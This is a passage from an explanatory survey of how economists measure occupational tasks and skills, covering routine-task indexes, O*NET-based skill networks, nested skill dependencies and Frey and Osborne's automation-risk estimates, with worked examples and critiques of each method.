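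Among equally complex occupations, routine intensity no longer predicted wages or wage growth, though it did predict slightly slower employment growth. Wages of machine operators, who do typical routine work, grew about as fast as those of truck drivers. Many crafts count as routine but are complex, and they did well. Many middle-ranking jobs in finance and insurance are also complex but count as routine because strict procedures limit the decisions workers can make.

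This is a serious problem when a routine score is used to predict pay, though less so when it is used to predict employment. But complexity also has weaknesses as an explanation. A score made from critical thinking and problem-solving is close to a general measure of skill, and employers have always paid more for skill. The ratings also come from the 2015 edition of O*NET, ten years after the period they are supposed to explain. If well-paid occupations became more complex in the meantime, the score partly reflects the result of the change rather than its cause.

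### Choosing the items

All of these scores depend on which items researchers choose. Autor and colleagues checked theirs by replacing each rating with a combination of four related ones. Most of the results held up, but the estimated link between computer use and the fall in routine cognitive work in the 1980s shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. With the combined measures, computer use was also linked to growth in interactive work during the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect. Autor and colleagues considered these measures less faithful to their concepts, but conceded that "variable choice does matter".

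O*NET offers a much wider choice. The edition that Caines and colleagues used has 277 descriptors, so a researcher could pick three in about 3.5 million ways. Mühlbach warns in *occ2vec* that researchers may be tempted to select the items that fit their story. Selecting items this way is a form of overfitting, because the score matches the data at hand but may fail on other data.

Mühlbach reduces the researcher's choice of items by using text. A language model converts each occupation's O*NET description, tasks and attributes into a list of 1,024 numbers, and does the same for a written definition of, say, routine work. The closer the two lists, the higher the occupation's score. The results agree well with the established abstract, routine and manual scores, which suggests that those scores don't depend on a lucky choice of items. However, the researcher still has to choose a definition,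 and both methods rely on O*NET, so they would share any errors in its descriptions.

Workers' own reports of their analytical, routine and manual tasks provide a more independent check. Autor and Handel's *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013) found that these reports helped to explain pay. But these kinds of task don't divide occupations as neatly as a single score implies. Using more detailed measures, Scotese found abstract tasks throughout the economy, with graduates more likely to do some and workers without degrees more likely to do others.

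### Why language models break the rule

The theory behind the index assumes that somebody must tell a computer exactly what to do. In 2003, Autor and colleagues described this as a limit of the technology at the time. They noted that neural networks, which find patterns in examples, were being developed but had so far played little part in the spread of computers.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes rules for making a good legal argument or a plausible diagnosis. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts a large collection of human writing well, and those numbers come to reflect patterns that the writers followed but couldn't state. The finished model still runs on exact instructions, but they specify arithmetic rather than how to argue a case. Polanyi's remark is still true of people,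 but we can no longer use it to work out which tasks a machine can do.

Legal writing and medical diagnosis were two of the original examples of work that computers would complement rather than replace, but language models can now do much of both. A language model cannot assemble a product by itself, although repetitive assembly is among the most routine kinds of work. The invented manager has the lowest index of the three workers, at −2.08, but may spend most of the day planning, summarising and answering messages, all of which a language model can do.

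Reversing the index would not fix it, because language models can also do much of the clerk's record-keeping and can't do the cleaner's work, even though the cleaner's index is closer to the manager's than to the clerk's. For this technology, whether a job involves working with information or objects matters more than whether it is routine. The occupations to which Mühlbach gave high AI scores resembled those with a lot of abstract work, and tended to require more education and pay better. Later exposure scores are therefore based on what AI can do rather than on whether a task follows rules.

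AI can also change a task without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish between making tasks faster, making them simpler and automating them. If AI makes a complex task simpler, more people can do it, and those who already do it may lose some of the extra pay they received for having a scarce skill. The routine index does not capture this effect, because it describes the task as it was before the technology arrived.

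## Building a network of skills from job requirements

Two occupations can have similar task scores even though hardly anyone could move from one to the other. MIT Media Lab's *Skillscape* gives the example of civil engineers and doctors, who both have long educations, high pay and a lot of nonroutine analytical work, but few skills that carry over. To explain this, researchers need to know which skills jobs combine. A skill network records these combinations by making each skill a point and linking two skills strongly if the same occupations tend to rely on both.

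A list of scores can show that a job requires programming, but a network also shows which other skills such jobs tend to require. Those skills affect what programming is worth and which jobs a programmer could move to next. *What is the Price of a Skill?* (Stephany and Teutloff, 2022) linked skills that occur in the same freelance projects and found that a skill was worth more if workers could combine it with many other well-paid skills. It also found that freelancers mostly use Microsoft Word, which might be classed as an IT skill, alongside administrative skills.

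### From ratings to links

*Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills* (Alabdulkareem, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) built an influential skill network from O*NET. Frank, one of the paper's two lead authors, explains the method at length in a doctoral thesis, *The Complexity of the Future of Work* (2019).

They started with a table of 672 occupations and 161 "skills", a term that covered O*NET's skills, abilities, knowledge areas and general work activities. Each cell held the importance of one skill to one occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

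Some skills matter in almost every job. With raw ratings, communicating with supervisors and colleagues would have strong links to nearly everything. The researchers therefore tested whether an occupation relies on a skill more than occupations do on average. They used a ratio called revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which economists also use to identify the goods that a country specialises in exporting:

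RCA = (x / X) / (t / T)

Here x is the skill's rating in the occupation, X is the sum of all the occupation's ratings, t is the sum of the skill's ratings across all occupations, and T is the sum of every rating in the table.

Suppose mathematics accounts for 0.8% of all the ratings in the table. In one occupation it has a rating of 0.6, and the occupation's ratings add up to 50. Its share is 0.6 / 50 = 1.2%, so the RCA is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. In a more demanding occupation mathematics also has a rating of 0.6, but the ratings add up to 90. Its share is 0.67%, so the RCA is 0.83. Mathematics is equally important in both occupations, but only in the less demanding one is its share larger than in the table as a whole.

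The researchers then replaced each ratio with a yes or a no. If the RCA is above 1, the occupation relies on the skill, and otherwise it doesn't. For five occupations, part of the resulting table might look like this:

| Occupation | Relies on mathematics | Relies on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Yes | Yes |
| Statistician | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant | Yes | No |
| Surveyor | Yes | No |
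| Cleaner | No | No |

The strength of the link between two skills is the number of occupations that rely on both, divided by the larger of the two single counts:

θ = n(both) / max(n₁, n₂)

Four occupations rely on mathematics, two on programming, and two on both, so the link is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

Dividing by the larger count keeps common skills from having strong links to everything. Every occupation that relies on programming also relies on mathematics, but only half of those that rely on mathematics also rely on programming. The formula always gives the smaller fraction, here one half, so it discards the difference between the two. Directed networks use that difference to work out which skill depends on the other.

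Repeating the calculation for all 12,880 pairs of skills produces the network. Researchers still use the formula. *Rebuilding Startups* (2026), for example, applies it as an alternative measure of how well skills complement each other in young companies.

### Two clusters, pay and job moves

The researchers grouped the skills using the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with stronger links inside them than between them, without the number of groups being set in advance. It found one group of social and cognitive skills, such as negotiation, writing, mathematics and programming, and another of sensory and physical skills, such as manual dexterity, stamina, night vision and repairing equipment.

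These labels are approximate. Physics, chemistry and engineering are in the sensory and physical cluster, probably because many jobs that rely on them also involve machinery. Assisting and caring for others is in the social and cognitive cluster, although a lot of care work is physical.

Modularity compares the strength of the links inside the groups with what would be expected by chance. The network's modularity is 0.159, compared with an average of about 0.023 when Frank shuffled the link weights at random 100 times. The division is therefore real, but 0.159 is far below the maximum of 1, so the groups are still linked to each other. Published pictures of the network make the groups look more separate than they are because they leave out links weaker than 0.6.

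The clusters are somewhat related to pay. Occupations with a larger share of their total ratings in social and cognitive skills tend to have higher annual wages (a correlation of 0.42). In a regression, this share by itself explains 15% of the variation in wages, compared with 12% for a measure of routine work and 30% for the plain sum of an occupation's ratings. Routine work, total ratings and education together explain 42%, and adding the social and cognitive share raises this to 49%.

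The pattern among cities is weaker. Cities that rely more on social and cognitive skills have higher household incomes, with a correlation of 0.25, but the relationship became negative when Frank controlled for the education of each city's workers. The positive correlation may therefore have mainly reflected education.

To study job moves, the researchers used records of 5,400 occupation changes by American workers between 2014 and 2015. For each skill that a worker's old occupation did not rely on, they measured how close it was to the skills that the occupation did rely on:

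proximity = (sum of the skill's links to those skills) / (sum of all the skill's links)

If a skill's links add up to 40, and its links to skills that the old occupation relies on add up to 30, its proximity is 0.75. The higher the proximity, the more likely the new occupation was to rely on the skill. Proximity predicted this better than the skill's original rating or RCA did. It also helped predict which skills whole occupations and cities would begin to rely on between 2010 and 2015.

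Workers who left strongly physical or strongly cognitive occupations also changed their mix of skills less than they would have if they had chosen a new occupation at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because licences, location and pay also restrict people's choices. The researchers inferred workers' skills from their occupations, so a worker counts as acquiring a skill simply by taking a job that relies on it.

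MIT Media Lab goes further and describes some workers as "stuck" between the two clusters, because many people work in occupations with a middling share of cognitive skills. But a count of workers at one moment doesn't show whether they are trying to leave. The job moves even suggest the opposite, since people who left middling occupations changed their mix of skills by more than a random choice would have produced.

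### Skills that one person has

O*NET averages over workers whose jobs differ, so an occupation can appear to need two skills that none of its workers use together. Anderson (2017) avoided this problem in *Skill networks and measures of complex human capital* by linking two skills when the same freelancer in an online labour market had both.

Freelancers with diverse skills earned more than specialists, though for different reasons. Anderson distinguished "jacks-of-all-trades", who can use their skills separately on many kinds of project, such as translating novels and keeping accounts, from "synergistic" workers, who can use their skills together. For example, a freelancer who combines statistics with medical writing can take on a project that neither a statistician nor a writer could do alone. Synergistic workers earned more on average. This fits the idea that a skill's value depends on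 the skills it is combined with, although freelancers who learn rare combinations may also be more able or ambitious than others.

*Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) applies a similar approach to 2.4 million American workers on LinkedIn, who listed 16,753 different skills. It groups the skills into domains and measures each worker's breadth by the effective number of domains in their profile. A worker whose skills are split equally between two domains scores 2, but a worker with nine skills in one domain and a single skill in another scores only about 1.4.

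Workers with more specialised skills tended to be in better-paid occupations, while those with more diverse skills were more likely to change roles and add new skills. The researchers also compared each worker's skill diversity with the highest found among equally specialised workers. Those closest to this maximum were more likely to be promoted and to move into occupations less exposed to automation. The study measured skills in 2020–2022 and career changes in 2023–2025, so the career changes can't have caused the earlier skill profiles. But workers who were already planning a move may have broadened their skills first.

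### Links stronger than chance

Two skills can share occupations by chance. In the example of five occupations, ten different pairs of occupations could rely on programming, and in six of those pairs both occupations rely on mathematics. So even if the skills were unrelated, there would be a 60% chance that both programming occupations also relied on mathematics. The link weight of 0.5 does not account for this. With hundreds of occupations, a complete overlap is much less likely by chance, but two common skills will still share many occupations.

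Aufiero, De Marzo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages*, addressed this in two steps. They gave less weight to occupations that require many skills, since such occupations link almost everything to everything else:

B = (sum of 1/d over occupations that require both skills) / max(n₁, n₂)

Here d is the number of skills an occupation requires. If the software developer requires ten skills and the statistician five, the link between mathematics and programming is (1/10 + 1/5) / 4 = 0.075. The researchers then compared each link with those in randomised tables that preserved, on average, the number of skills per occupation and the number of occupations per skill. They kept only the links that were significantly stronger than in the randomised tables.

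Their network also has two main groups, but the skills are divided differently. One group contains scientific and technical skills, the other contains communication and humanities skills, and business and management skills connect the two. Every clustering algorithm they tried produced the technical group, but the rest of the division varied.

Broad occupational categories can create misleading links between skills, and filtering out chance links doesn't remove them. When Aufiero and colleagues used only 95 categories, they found links between medicine and law, and between food production and accounting, because each category combined jobs that required unrelated skills. They therefore built the skill network from 873 detailed occupations.

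### Measuring the complexity of a job

The same table of occupations and skills can be used to rank jobs by complexity. Tacchella and colleagues, a group of physicists, developed the method in 2012 to rank countries by their exports: a country that exports many sophisticated goods probably has capabilities that others lack. Aufiero and colleagues treated jobs as the countries and skills as the goods. They calculated the "fitness" of a job and the complexity of a skill from each other:

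F = sum of Q over the skills the job requires

Q = 1 / (sum of 1/F over the jobs that require the skill)

F is the job's fitness and Q is the skill's complexity. A computer starts with arbitrary values and repeats the two calculations, rescaling the results, until the rankings stop changing. The second formula gives great weight to simple jobs, because a skill that a simple job requires can't be very complex. If only two jobs require a skill and both have a fitness of 2, the skill's complexity is 1 / (½ + ½) = 1. If one of the jobs has a fitness of 0.2 instead, the complexity falls to 1 / (½ + 5), or about 0.18.

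Fitness is high for top executives, architects and life scientists and low for food preparation workers and financial clerks. Pay generally rises with fitness but varies greatly among the most complex jobs, so skill requirements alone evidently don't determine pay there. Managers, for example, have similar skills to specialists in business and finance but usually earn more. Pay also differs among managers, with food service managers earning about $61,000 a year and engineering managers about $158,000.

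Aufiero and colleagues also measured how coherent each job's skills are by averaging the strength of the links between them. Highly coherent jobs, such as machine operation and clerical work, require skills that usually occur together. No occupation with a coherence above about 0.45 paid more than $60,000, while pay in less coherent occupations ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. Well-paid jobs therefore seem to require an unusual combination of skills, but such a combination doesn't guarantee high pay.

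### A third group of general skills

RCA measures what is distinctive about an occupation, so it tends to obscure skills that nearly all occupations need. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity*, kept these skills visible with a simpler test, which counts a skill as required if its O*NET importance to the occupation is at least 3 out of 5. They used the same link formula as Alabdulkareem and colleagues but found three groups: 31 general skills (such as active listening and coordination), 41 cognitive skills and 48 physical skills.

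High-skilled occupations require more of the general skills than low-skilled ones do, a difference that dividing skills into only cognitive and physical doesn't show. On average, high-skilled occupations require 34% of the cognitive skills and low-skilled occupations require 34% of the physical skills, so each group is equally specialised in its own field. But high-skilled occupations require 94% of the general skills, compared with 59% for low-skilled ones.

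Lee, Jeong and Lee also ranked occupations and skills by repeated averaging. They first counted how many occupations require each skill. Fairly few occupations require psychology or repairing, so the two skills rank close together by this measure. They then replaced each skill's value with the average for the occupations that require it, and each occupation's value with the average for its skills, and repeated both steps. Psychology gradually moved towards other cognitive skills and repairing towards other physical ones, because the occupations that require psychology differ from those that require repairing.

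General skills also alter the relationship between specialised skills and pay. In occupations with an average share of general skills, a cognitive share one standard deviation higher goes with wages 0.29 standard deviations higher. When the general share is one standard deviation above average, the figure is 0.62. For physical skills, the corresponding figures are −0.17 and −0.02. The researchers conclude that general skills can even turn the wage penalty for physical skills into an advantage, but by their figures this would require a general share more than 1.1 standard deviations above average. Few strongly physical occupations could have a general share that high, because the general, cognitive and physical shares add up to one.

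### The cut-off and the list of skills

A yes-or-no table treats an occupation with an RCA of 1.01 the same as one with an RCA of 3, and differently from one with 0.99. In the example of five occupations, if the accountant's RCA for programming were 0.99 and a slightly higher rating took it past 1, the link between mathematics and programming would jump from 0.5 to 0.75. With hundreds of occupations, a single change matters much less, but many ratings may be close to the cut-off. This is a particular concern when the cut-off is an importance rating of 3, because O*NET's importance ratings are concentrated around that value. Lee, Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the choice of cut-off can affect their complexity rankings.

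The results also depend on which items are on the list. Shutters and Waters (2020), in *Inferring Networks of Interdependent Labor Skills to Illuminate Urban Economic Structure*, linked skills that were unusually prominent in the same American metropolitan areas, rather than in the same occupations. With O*NET's 161 rated items, they again found a division between physical and cognitive skills, which is good evidence that the division doesn't depend on one particular formula. But the division disappeared when they used a list of 322 work activities, which O*NET marks only as present or absent.

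| Study | O*NET items in the network | Groups of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulkareem and colleagues | 161: skills, abilities, knowledge, general work activities | Social and cognitive; sensory and physical |
| Lee, Jeong and Lee | 120: skills, abilities, knowledge | General; cognitive; physical |
| Aufiero and colleagues | 68: skills, knowledge | Scientific and technical; communication and humanities |
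| Shutters and Waters | 161 rated items | Physical; two groups of cognitive skills |
| Shutters and Waters | 322 work activities | Four groups with no obvious meaning |

Shutters and Waters suggest that the activities form less meaningful groups because the list doesn't distinguish essential activities from marginal ones. The kind of item included may also affect the groups. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2023), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, left out work activities because they see them as descriptions of jobs rather than skills. Aufiero and colleagues left out abilities, so their network could not contain a cluster based on stamina and dexterity.

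O*NET's wording also limits what a network can show. Some items are near-duplicates, such as reading comprehension and written comprehension, so a strong link between them is little evidence of how workers combine different skills. Other items are too broad. Installation is one skill for both plumbers and software developers, although they install very different things. Programming is also a single item, so the network can't show when employers begin to want a different programming language. LinkedIn profiles are much more detailed, but they don't represent all workers.

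### Why skills occur together

Network studies often call a strong link between two skills "complementarity", which suggests that each skill makes the other more productive. Alabdulkareem and colleagues define the term more loosely, to include skills that workers have together because they are easy to learn together. The difference matters for training because if two skills appear together only because the same degree course teaches them, learning one won't necessarily increase the value of the other.

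Skills can even appear together because they serve the same purpose. *The value of complementary co-workers* (Neffke, 2019) examined this possibility using records of Swedish workers from 2001 to 2010, though it compared 491 types of education rather than individual skills. One network linked types of education often found in the same workplace. Another linked those that led to the same occupations, which suggests that people with either education could replace each other. Doctors and medical secretaries, for example, work together but can't do each other's jobs.

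Neffke then calculated how closely each worker was linked to their colleagues in the two networks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.69, so many colleagues who seemed to complement each other could also have replaced each other. Workers earned more when they had many colleagues with related education but few who could replace them. Neffke studied combinations of people, so the correlation may not hold for skills within one person. But it is a strong reason not to treat co-occurrence alone as evidence of complementarity.

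This uncertainty limits what a skill network can predict about AI. Suppose AI makes programming much cheaper. Demand for mathematics should rise if mathematics complements programming and fall if it substitutes for programming. A link of 0.5 is compatible with either outcome. Frank acknowledges that predicting the effects of a technology that performs a particular skill also requires information on costs and demand, which the network doesn't contain.

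## Which skills depend on others

The links in a co-occurrence network have no direction, so they can't show whether one skill builds on another. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (final version 2025) gives the links a direction by comparing how often jobs that need each skill also need the other. It covers 120 of O*NET's skills, abilities and knowledge areas, and calls them all skills.

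### General and specific skills

The researchers first measured how widely the economy needs each skill. They took O*NET's 2019 ratings for 968 occupations and counted how many require the skill at each level from 0 to 7. Most occupations need a middling level of oral expression, so its counts peak around 3 or 4. Most need almost no programming, so its counts pile up near zero, with a thin tail of jobs that need a lot. A clustering algorithm then sorted the skills by the shape of these distributions:

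| Group | Skills | Median level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 3.34 | Oral expression, critical thinking, near vision |
| Intermediate | 43 | 2.37 | Negotiation, systems analysis, manual dexterity |
| Specific | 46 | 0.87 | Programming, repairing, fine arts, stamina |

General skills are the widely needed ones, and some, such as complex problem solving, are difficult. The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of choice. Three statistical tests favoured two, three and four groups, though the order of the skills from general to specific stayed the same. Near-duplicates can also fall into different groups. For example, O*NET's knowledge area "mathematics" counts as general and its skill "mathematics" as intermediate.

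### Giving a link a direction

To find dependencies, the researchers turned the levels into a yes-or-no table with a statistical filter, which keeps a skill only where its level in an occupation stands out from what chance would produce. They then calculated two probabilities for each pair of skills. In the earlier example of five occupations, where four rely on mathematics and two of those four also rely on programming, these are

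P(mathematics, given programming) = 2 / 2 = 1

P(programming, given mathematics) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

The first is much larger, so they drew an arrow from mathematics to programming, meaning that programming depends on mathematics.

This difference can arise even between unrelated skills. Suppose half of all jobs need mathematics, 2% need dynamic flexibility (the ability to bend and stretch quickly and repeatedly), and the two are unrelated. Half of the jobs that need flexibility will also need mathematics, but only 2% of the jobs that need mathematics will need flexibility. The researchers therefore kept a pair of skills only if the two appeared together in many more occupations than chance would predict.

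In the filtered table of *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, 29 occupations need programming and 284 need the skill of mathematics. By chance they would share 29 × 284 / 968, or about 8.5. The researchers required the overlap to exceed the chance figure by 4.75 standard deviations, so at least 20 of the 29 programming occupations had to need mathematics too. A second threshold removed pairs whose two probabilities were too close together.

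The final network has 1,796 arrows among 115 skills. The other five had no link that passed both tests. Some chains resemble a school curriculum, such as the one from deductive reasoning to mathematics to programming. Negotiation depends on oral expression and systems analysis.

However, although an arrow can show that two skills belong together, its direction shows only which one is more common. Both probabilities have the same numerator, the number of occupations that need both skills, so the larger probability is always the one with the smaller denominator. Every arrow therefore runs from the more common skill to the rarer one. Near vision is the most common requirement, needed in 703 occupations, so any link between it and programming would make programming depend on near vision.

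### Nested skills

The researchers borrowed the idea of nestedness from ecology. Plants and pollinators form a nested system if the few plants that a specialist insect visits are also visited by insects with broader tastes. Skills are nested if the occupations that need a rare skill also need the more common ones. To see whether a particular skill fits this pattern, the researchers calculated its contribution score:

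c = (N − m) / s

N is the nestedness of the real table. To get m and s, a computer randomly reassigns one skill among the occupations 5,000 times, keeping the number of occupations that need it the same, and recalculates nestedness each time. The mean of the results is m and their standard deviation is s. A positive score means the real table is more nested than the shuffled tables are on average.

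For the five occupations, suppose nestedness, N, is the number of jobs that need both a specialised skill and mathematics. For programming, N is 2. If two jobs were chosen at random, both would need mathematics in six cases out of ten and only one would in the other four, so the mean, m, is 1.6 and the standard deviation, s, is about 0.49. Programming's score is (2 − 1.6) / 0.49, or about 0.8. Suppose also that the surveyor and the cleaner both need repair skills. Only the surveyor also needs mathematics, so the score for repairing is (1 − 1.6) / 0.49, or about −1.2.

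In the real data too, programming has a positive score and repairing has a negative one. Jobs that need programming tend to need a broad set of general skills, while those that need repairing tend to need other specialised skills. Fewer general skills lead to repairing in the network. Of the 46 specific skills, 18 are nested, including biology, medicine, foreign languages and fine arts. The other 28 are un-nested, including stamina, night vision, installation and equipment maintenance.

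The two lists look a lot like the familiar division between cognitive and physical skills. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the 2023 draft asked whether the un-nested skills form a different, shallower nest, and pointed to a plausible physical chain from visualisation through perceptual speed and quality control to selecting equipment. The shuffling strengthens this objection because, according to the supplement to *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, it treats every occupation as equally likely to need a skill, regardless of education or industry. Repairing is as likely to be assigned to a job in a law firm as to one in a garage, so a skill concentrated in manual jobs will tend to get a negative score.

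But the score does correct some oddities in the earlier co-occurrence network. Physics and chemistry were in that network's physical cluster but count as nested here, which better fits the education and pay of the jobs that need them. Engineering remains un-nested.

### Pay and education

Occupations that need higher levels of nested skills require more education and pay more. However, most of the pay premium disappears when the comparison takes general skills into account. Hosseinioun and colleagues give figures for about 636,000 American workers, which convert to the following differences in pay for jobs that require a level one point higher:

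| | Without general skills | With general skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nested specific skills | 77% higher | 2% higher |
| Un-nested specific skills | 15% lower | 6% higher |

One point is a large difference, since the median level of a specific skill is only 0.87. When jobs need the same level of general skills, workers in those with more nested skills earn hardly any more. Un-nested skills appear to lower pay because the jobs that need them usually need less general skill. Repairing seems to raise pay, but repair jobs tend to lack other requirements that employers pay for.

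The researchers conclude that specialised skills raise pay only when they build on general skills. The figures fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which employers pay for general skills and nested skills happen to be common in the same jobs. Across 789 occupations, a one-point higher nested level is associated with 58% higher pay, but only 10% after adjusting for education, experience and training.

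Nestedness also explains little about differences in pay between nested skills. Another reviewer noted that programming and fine arts are both nested, although programmers earn far more than artists.

### The order in which people learn

O*NET describes what jobs require at one time, not how workers came to meet those requirements. If jobs that use calculus also use algebra, it doesn't follow that their workers learned algebra first. A reviewer made this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's review file, saying that the hierarchy reflects the order in which people apply skills, not the order in which they learn them. But data from a single point in time can't show the order in which people apply skills either.

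Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe learning. They assume that people seldom acquire a skill long before they need it, because learning takes effort and people earn nothing from a skill they don't use. This assumption is doubtful for many of the items on the list, since schools teach history, chemistry and foreign languages to millions of people whose jobs will never require them.

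The researchers also checked other sources for an order in which workers acquire skills. Occupations with older workers require higher levels of general and nested skills. The researchers then approximated careers between 1980 and 2022 by linking answers from people born in the same year in the Current Population Survey, a US household survey. General and nested skills rose steeply until about age 30, while un-nested skills fell slightly.

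The third source was 20 million résumés containing 70 million job moves. Some moves were implausible, such as from janitor to chief executive within months, so the researchers dropped very short jobs and moves within the same occupation. In the remaining 12.6 million moves, general and nested skills grew over roughly the first five job changes. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's jobs, the growth disappeared.

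These results are good evidence that people tend to move into jobs with higher general and nested requirements. They are weaker evidence about learning because the study, like the earlier one of job moves, inferred workers' skills from their occupations. General skills also kept growing alongside nested ones, which the study takes as a reason to doubt that people simply learn the basics first and then specialise.

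Nursing shows that a career sequence can have several causes. Of the nurse practitioners in the résumé data, 81.5% had started as registered nurses, and their new jobs required more knowledge of medicine, biology and chemistry and stronger general skills, such as complex problem solving. This matches the arrows in the network. But American nurse practitioners must first qualify as registered nurses, so licensing rules would produce the same sequence even if the skills could be learned in any order.

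A comparison of Hispanic and white workers comes closer to testing a specific dependency. If some nested skills depend on English, recent immigrants should be furthest behind in those skills. The researchers used the network to identify the nested skills most dependent on language, including programming, history and managing financial resources. The gap in these skills was largest for Hispanic immigrants who had arrived within the past year and smallest for Hispanic workers born in the United States. The gap in the other nested skills didn't follow this pattern. The result supports the idea that poor English keeps people out of certain jobs, even though some of these people may already have the other skills those jobs need.

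Seniority could also explain part of the hierarchy, if firms give people more varied duties as they rise. The main results held when the analyses were repeated without managers and then without social skills. This makes promotion into management an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out seniority within other occupations.

### A more nested economy

Between 2005 and 2019, the table of skills and occupations became more nested by all four measures the researchers used:

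| Measure | What it captures | 2005 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard score | Pairs of skills that replace each other across jobs (lower is more nested) | 438.67 | 356.4 |
| Temperature | Departures from a perfectly nested table (lower is more nested) | 40.07 | 31.89 |
| NODF | How far rarer skills fall within the range of commoner ones (higher is more nested) | 39.06 | 41.72 |
| Overlap index | Correct predictions of where a skill occurs (higher is more nested) | 573,873 | 651,030 |

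Most of the new links were in the nested part of the network, and a noticeable number ran from general skills to the most specialised nested ones. The un-nested part lost some links. Required levels of general and nested skills rose, and those of un-nested skills fell. The researchers worry that this makes it harder for people without good general skills to move up.

The comparison has weaknesses even though the four measures agree. O*NET reorganised its occupations between the two years, and Hosseinioun and colleagues warn that computing, engineering, health, management and business gained the most occupations with skill data. Nested skills are common in these fields. O*NET's change of raters in 2008 may also explain some of the difference. With only two years to compare, it is hard to separate these effects from a change in the work itself.

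### Nested skills and automation

The abstract of *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* describes skills that fit the nested structure as "less likely to be automated". This claim is based on an index of automation risk that Frey and Osborne first circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. The index rates occupations, so the paper derives a risk for each skill from those ratings, following a 2018 study of automation in cities. Skills with higher contribution scores had lower risks.

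The index is a forecast, made several years before ChatGPT, of which jobs computers would be able to do. A correlation with it shows that nested skills were common in jobs that looked safe in the 2010s. It doesn't show whether programming is safe now that language models write code. A later section covers programming's present exposure.

A skill that takes people a large investment to master isn't necessarily hard for AI to learn, which also weakens Hosseinioun and colleagues' suggestion that nested skills are safer. The investment makes a skill scarce among people, but a language model can learn programming from a vast supply of written code, without first studying algebra or spending years at work. Repairing has fewer prerequisites in the network, but a machine that repairs a boiler has to find the fault, reach it and handle the parts. Programming, the more nested skill, may well be easier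 for language models to automate.

*Soft Skills Matter Now More Than Ever, According to New Research* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2025) applies the research findings to generative AI and recommends that workers and firms keep developing soft skills. The pay results show that general skills were valuable in the jobs of 2019. But those results held up when the six skills that O*NET classes as social were left out, so they are not specifically evidence for soft skills. The general group also includes writing, reading comprehension and clerical knowledge, which language models can already supply in many tasks.

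## The first scores of exposure to AI

The automation index that Hosseinioun and colleagues used was the earliest of several scores that researchers built between 2013 and 2021. Language models couldn't yet rate tasks, so the researchers relied on experts, crowd workers, patents and records of AI research.

### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that machines that learn from data could take over much of the work that doesn't follow explicit rules. They expected three kinds of work to remain hard to automate for another decade or two: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding people. They called the obstacles to automating this work engineering bottlenecks.

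At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers looked at O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't. They chose only occupations they felt confident about. Thirty-seven received a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants. The other 33, including doctors, lawyers, waiters and plumbers, received a 0.

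Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings:

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Theirs learned how the nine ratings were related to the 70 labels, gave each of 702 occupations a number f, and converted it into a probability of full automation:

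P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.85 gives 70% and 3 gives 95%. The classifier can combine the ratings in complicated ways. For example, one rating may matter only when another is high.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and comparing its predictions for the other half with the labels, using 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. The labels therefore follow a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong, because the classifier would have reproduced a consistent labelling mistake just as well.

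Frey and Osborne called a probability above 70% high risk. By this definition, 47% of American workers were in high-risk occupations in 2010, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones. Occupations with higher pay and more educated workers tended to have lower risk.

Frey and Osborne stressed that they were estimating what technology could do, not how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Replying to critics in *Automation and the future of work*, they wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" (Osborne and Frey, 2018). But they had also written in the original paper that high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", so many readers understandably took the 47% as a forecast.

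### Doubts about the labels

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found some of the labels hard to justify. Accountants and auditors received a 1, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers and advising managers on changes in operations. The phrase "given enough data" also leaves out part of the work, because somebody has to collect the data. Of the 13 nonroutine cognitive occupations that the workshop labelled automatable, 12 have average or above-average ratings for getting information.

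The results for dexterity contradict Frey and Osborne's theory, which holds that handling objects is hard to automate and so predicts that jobs requiring more dexterity are safer. On a scale of 0 to 100, manual dexterity averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland got a similar result with simpler classifiers, so they attribute it to the labels rather than the statistical method.

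The headline figure also depends on the 70% cut-off, which has no particular basis in the theory. In their recalculation, the share of workers at high risk is 64% with a cut-off of 50% and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

Osborne and Frey think the classifier corrected some of the experts' mistakes. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier rated them as automatable, and a restaurant chain without waiters later opened. The chain shows only that some restaurants can do without waiters, whereas the label "automatable" was supposed to mean that machines could do everything a waiter does.

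### From 47% to 9%

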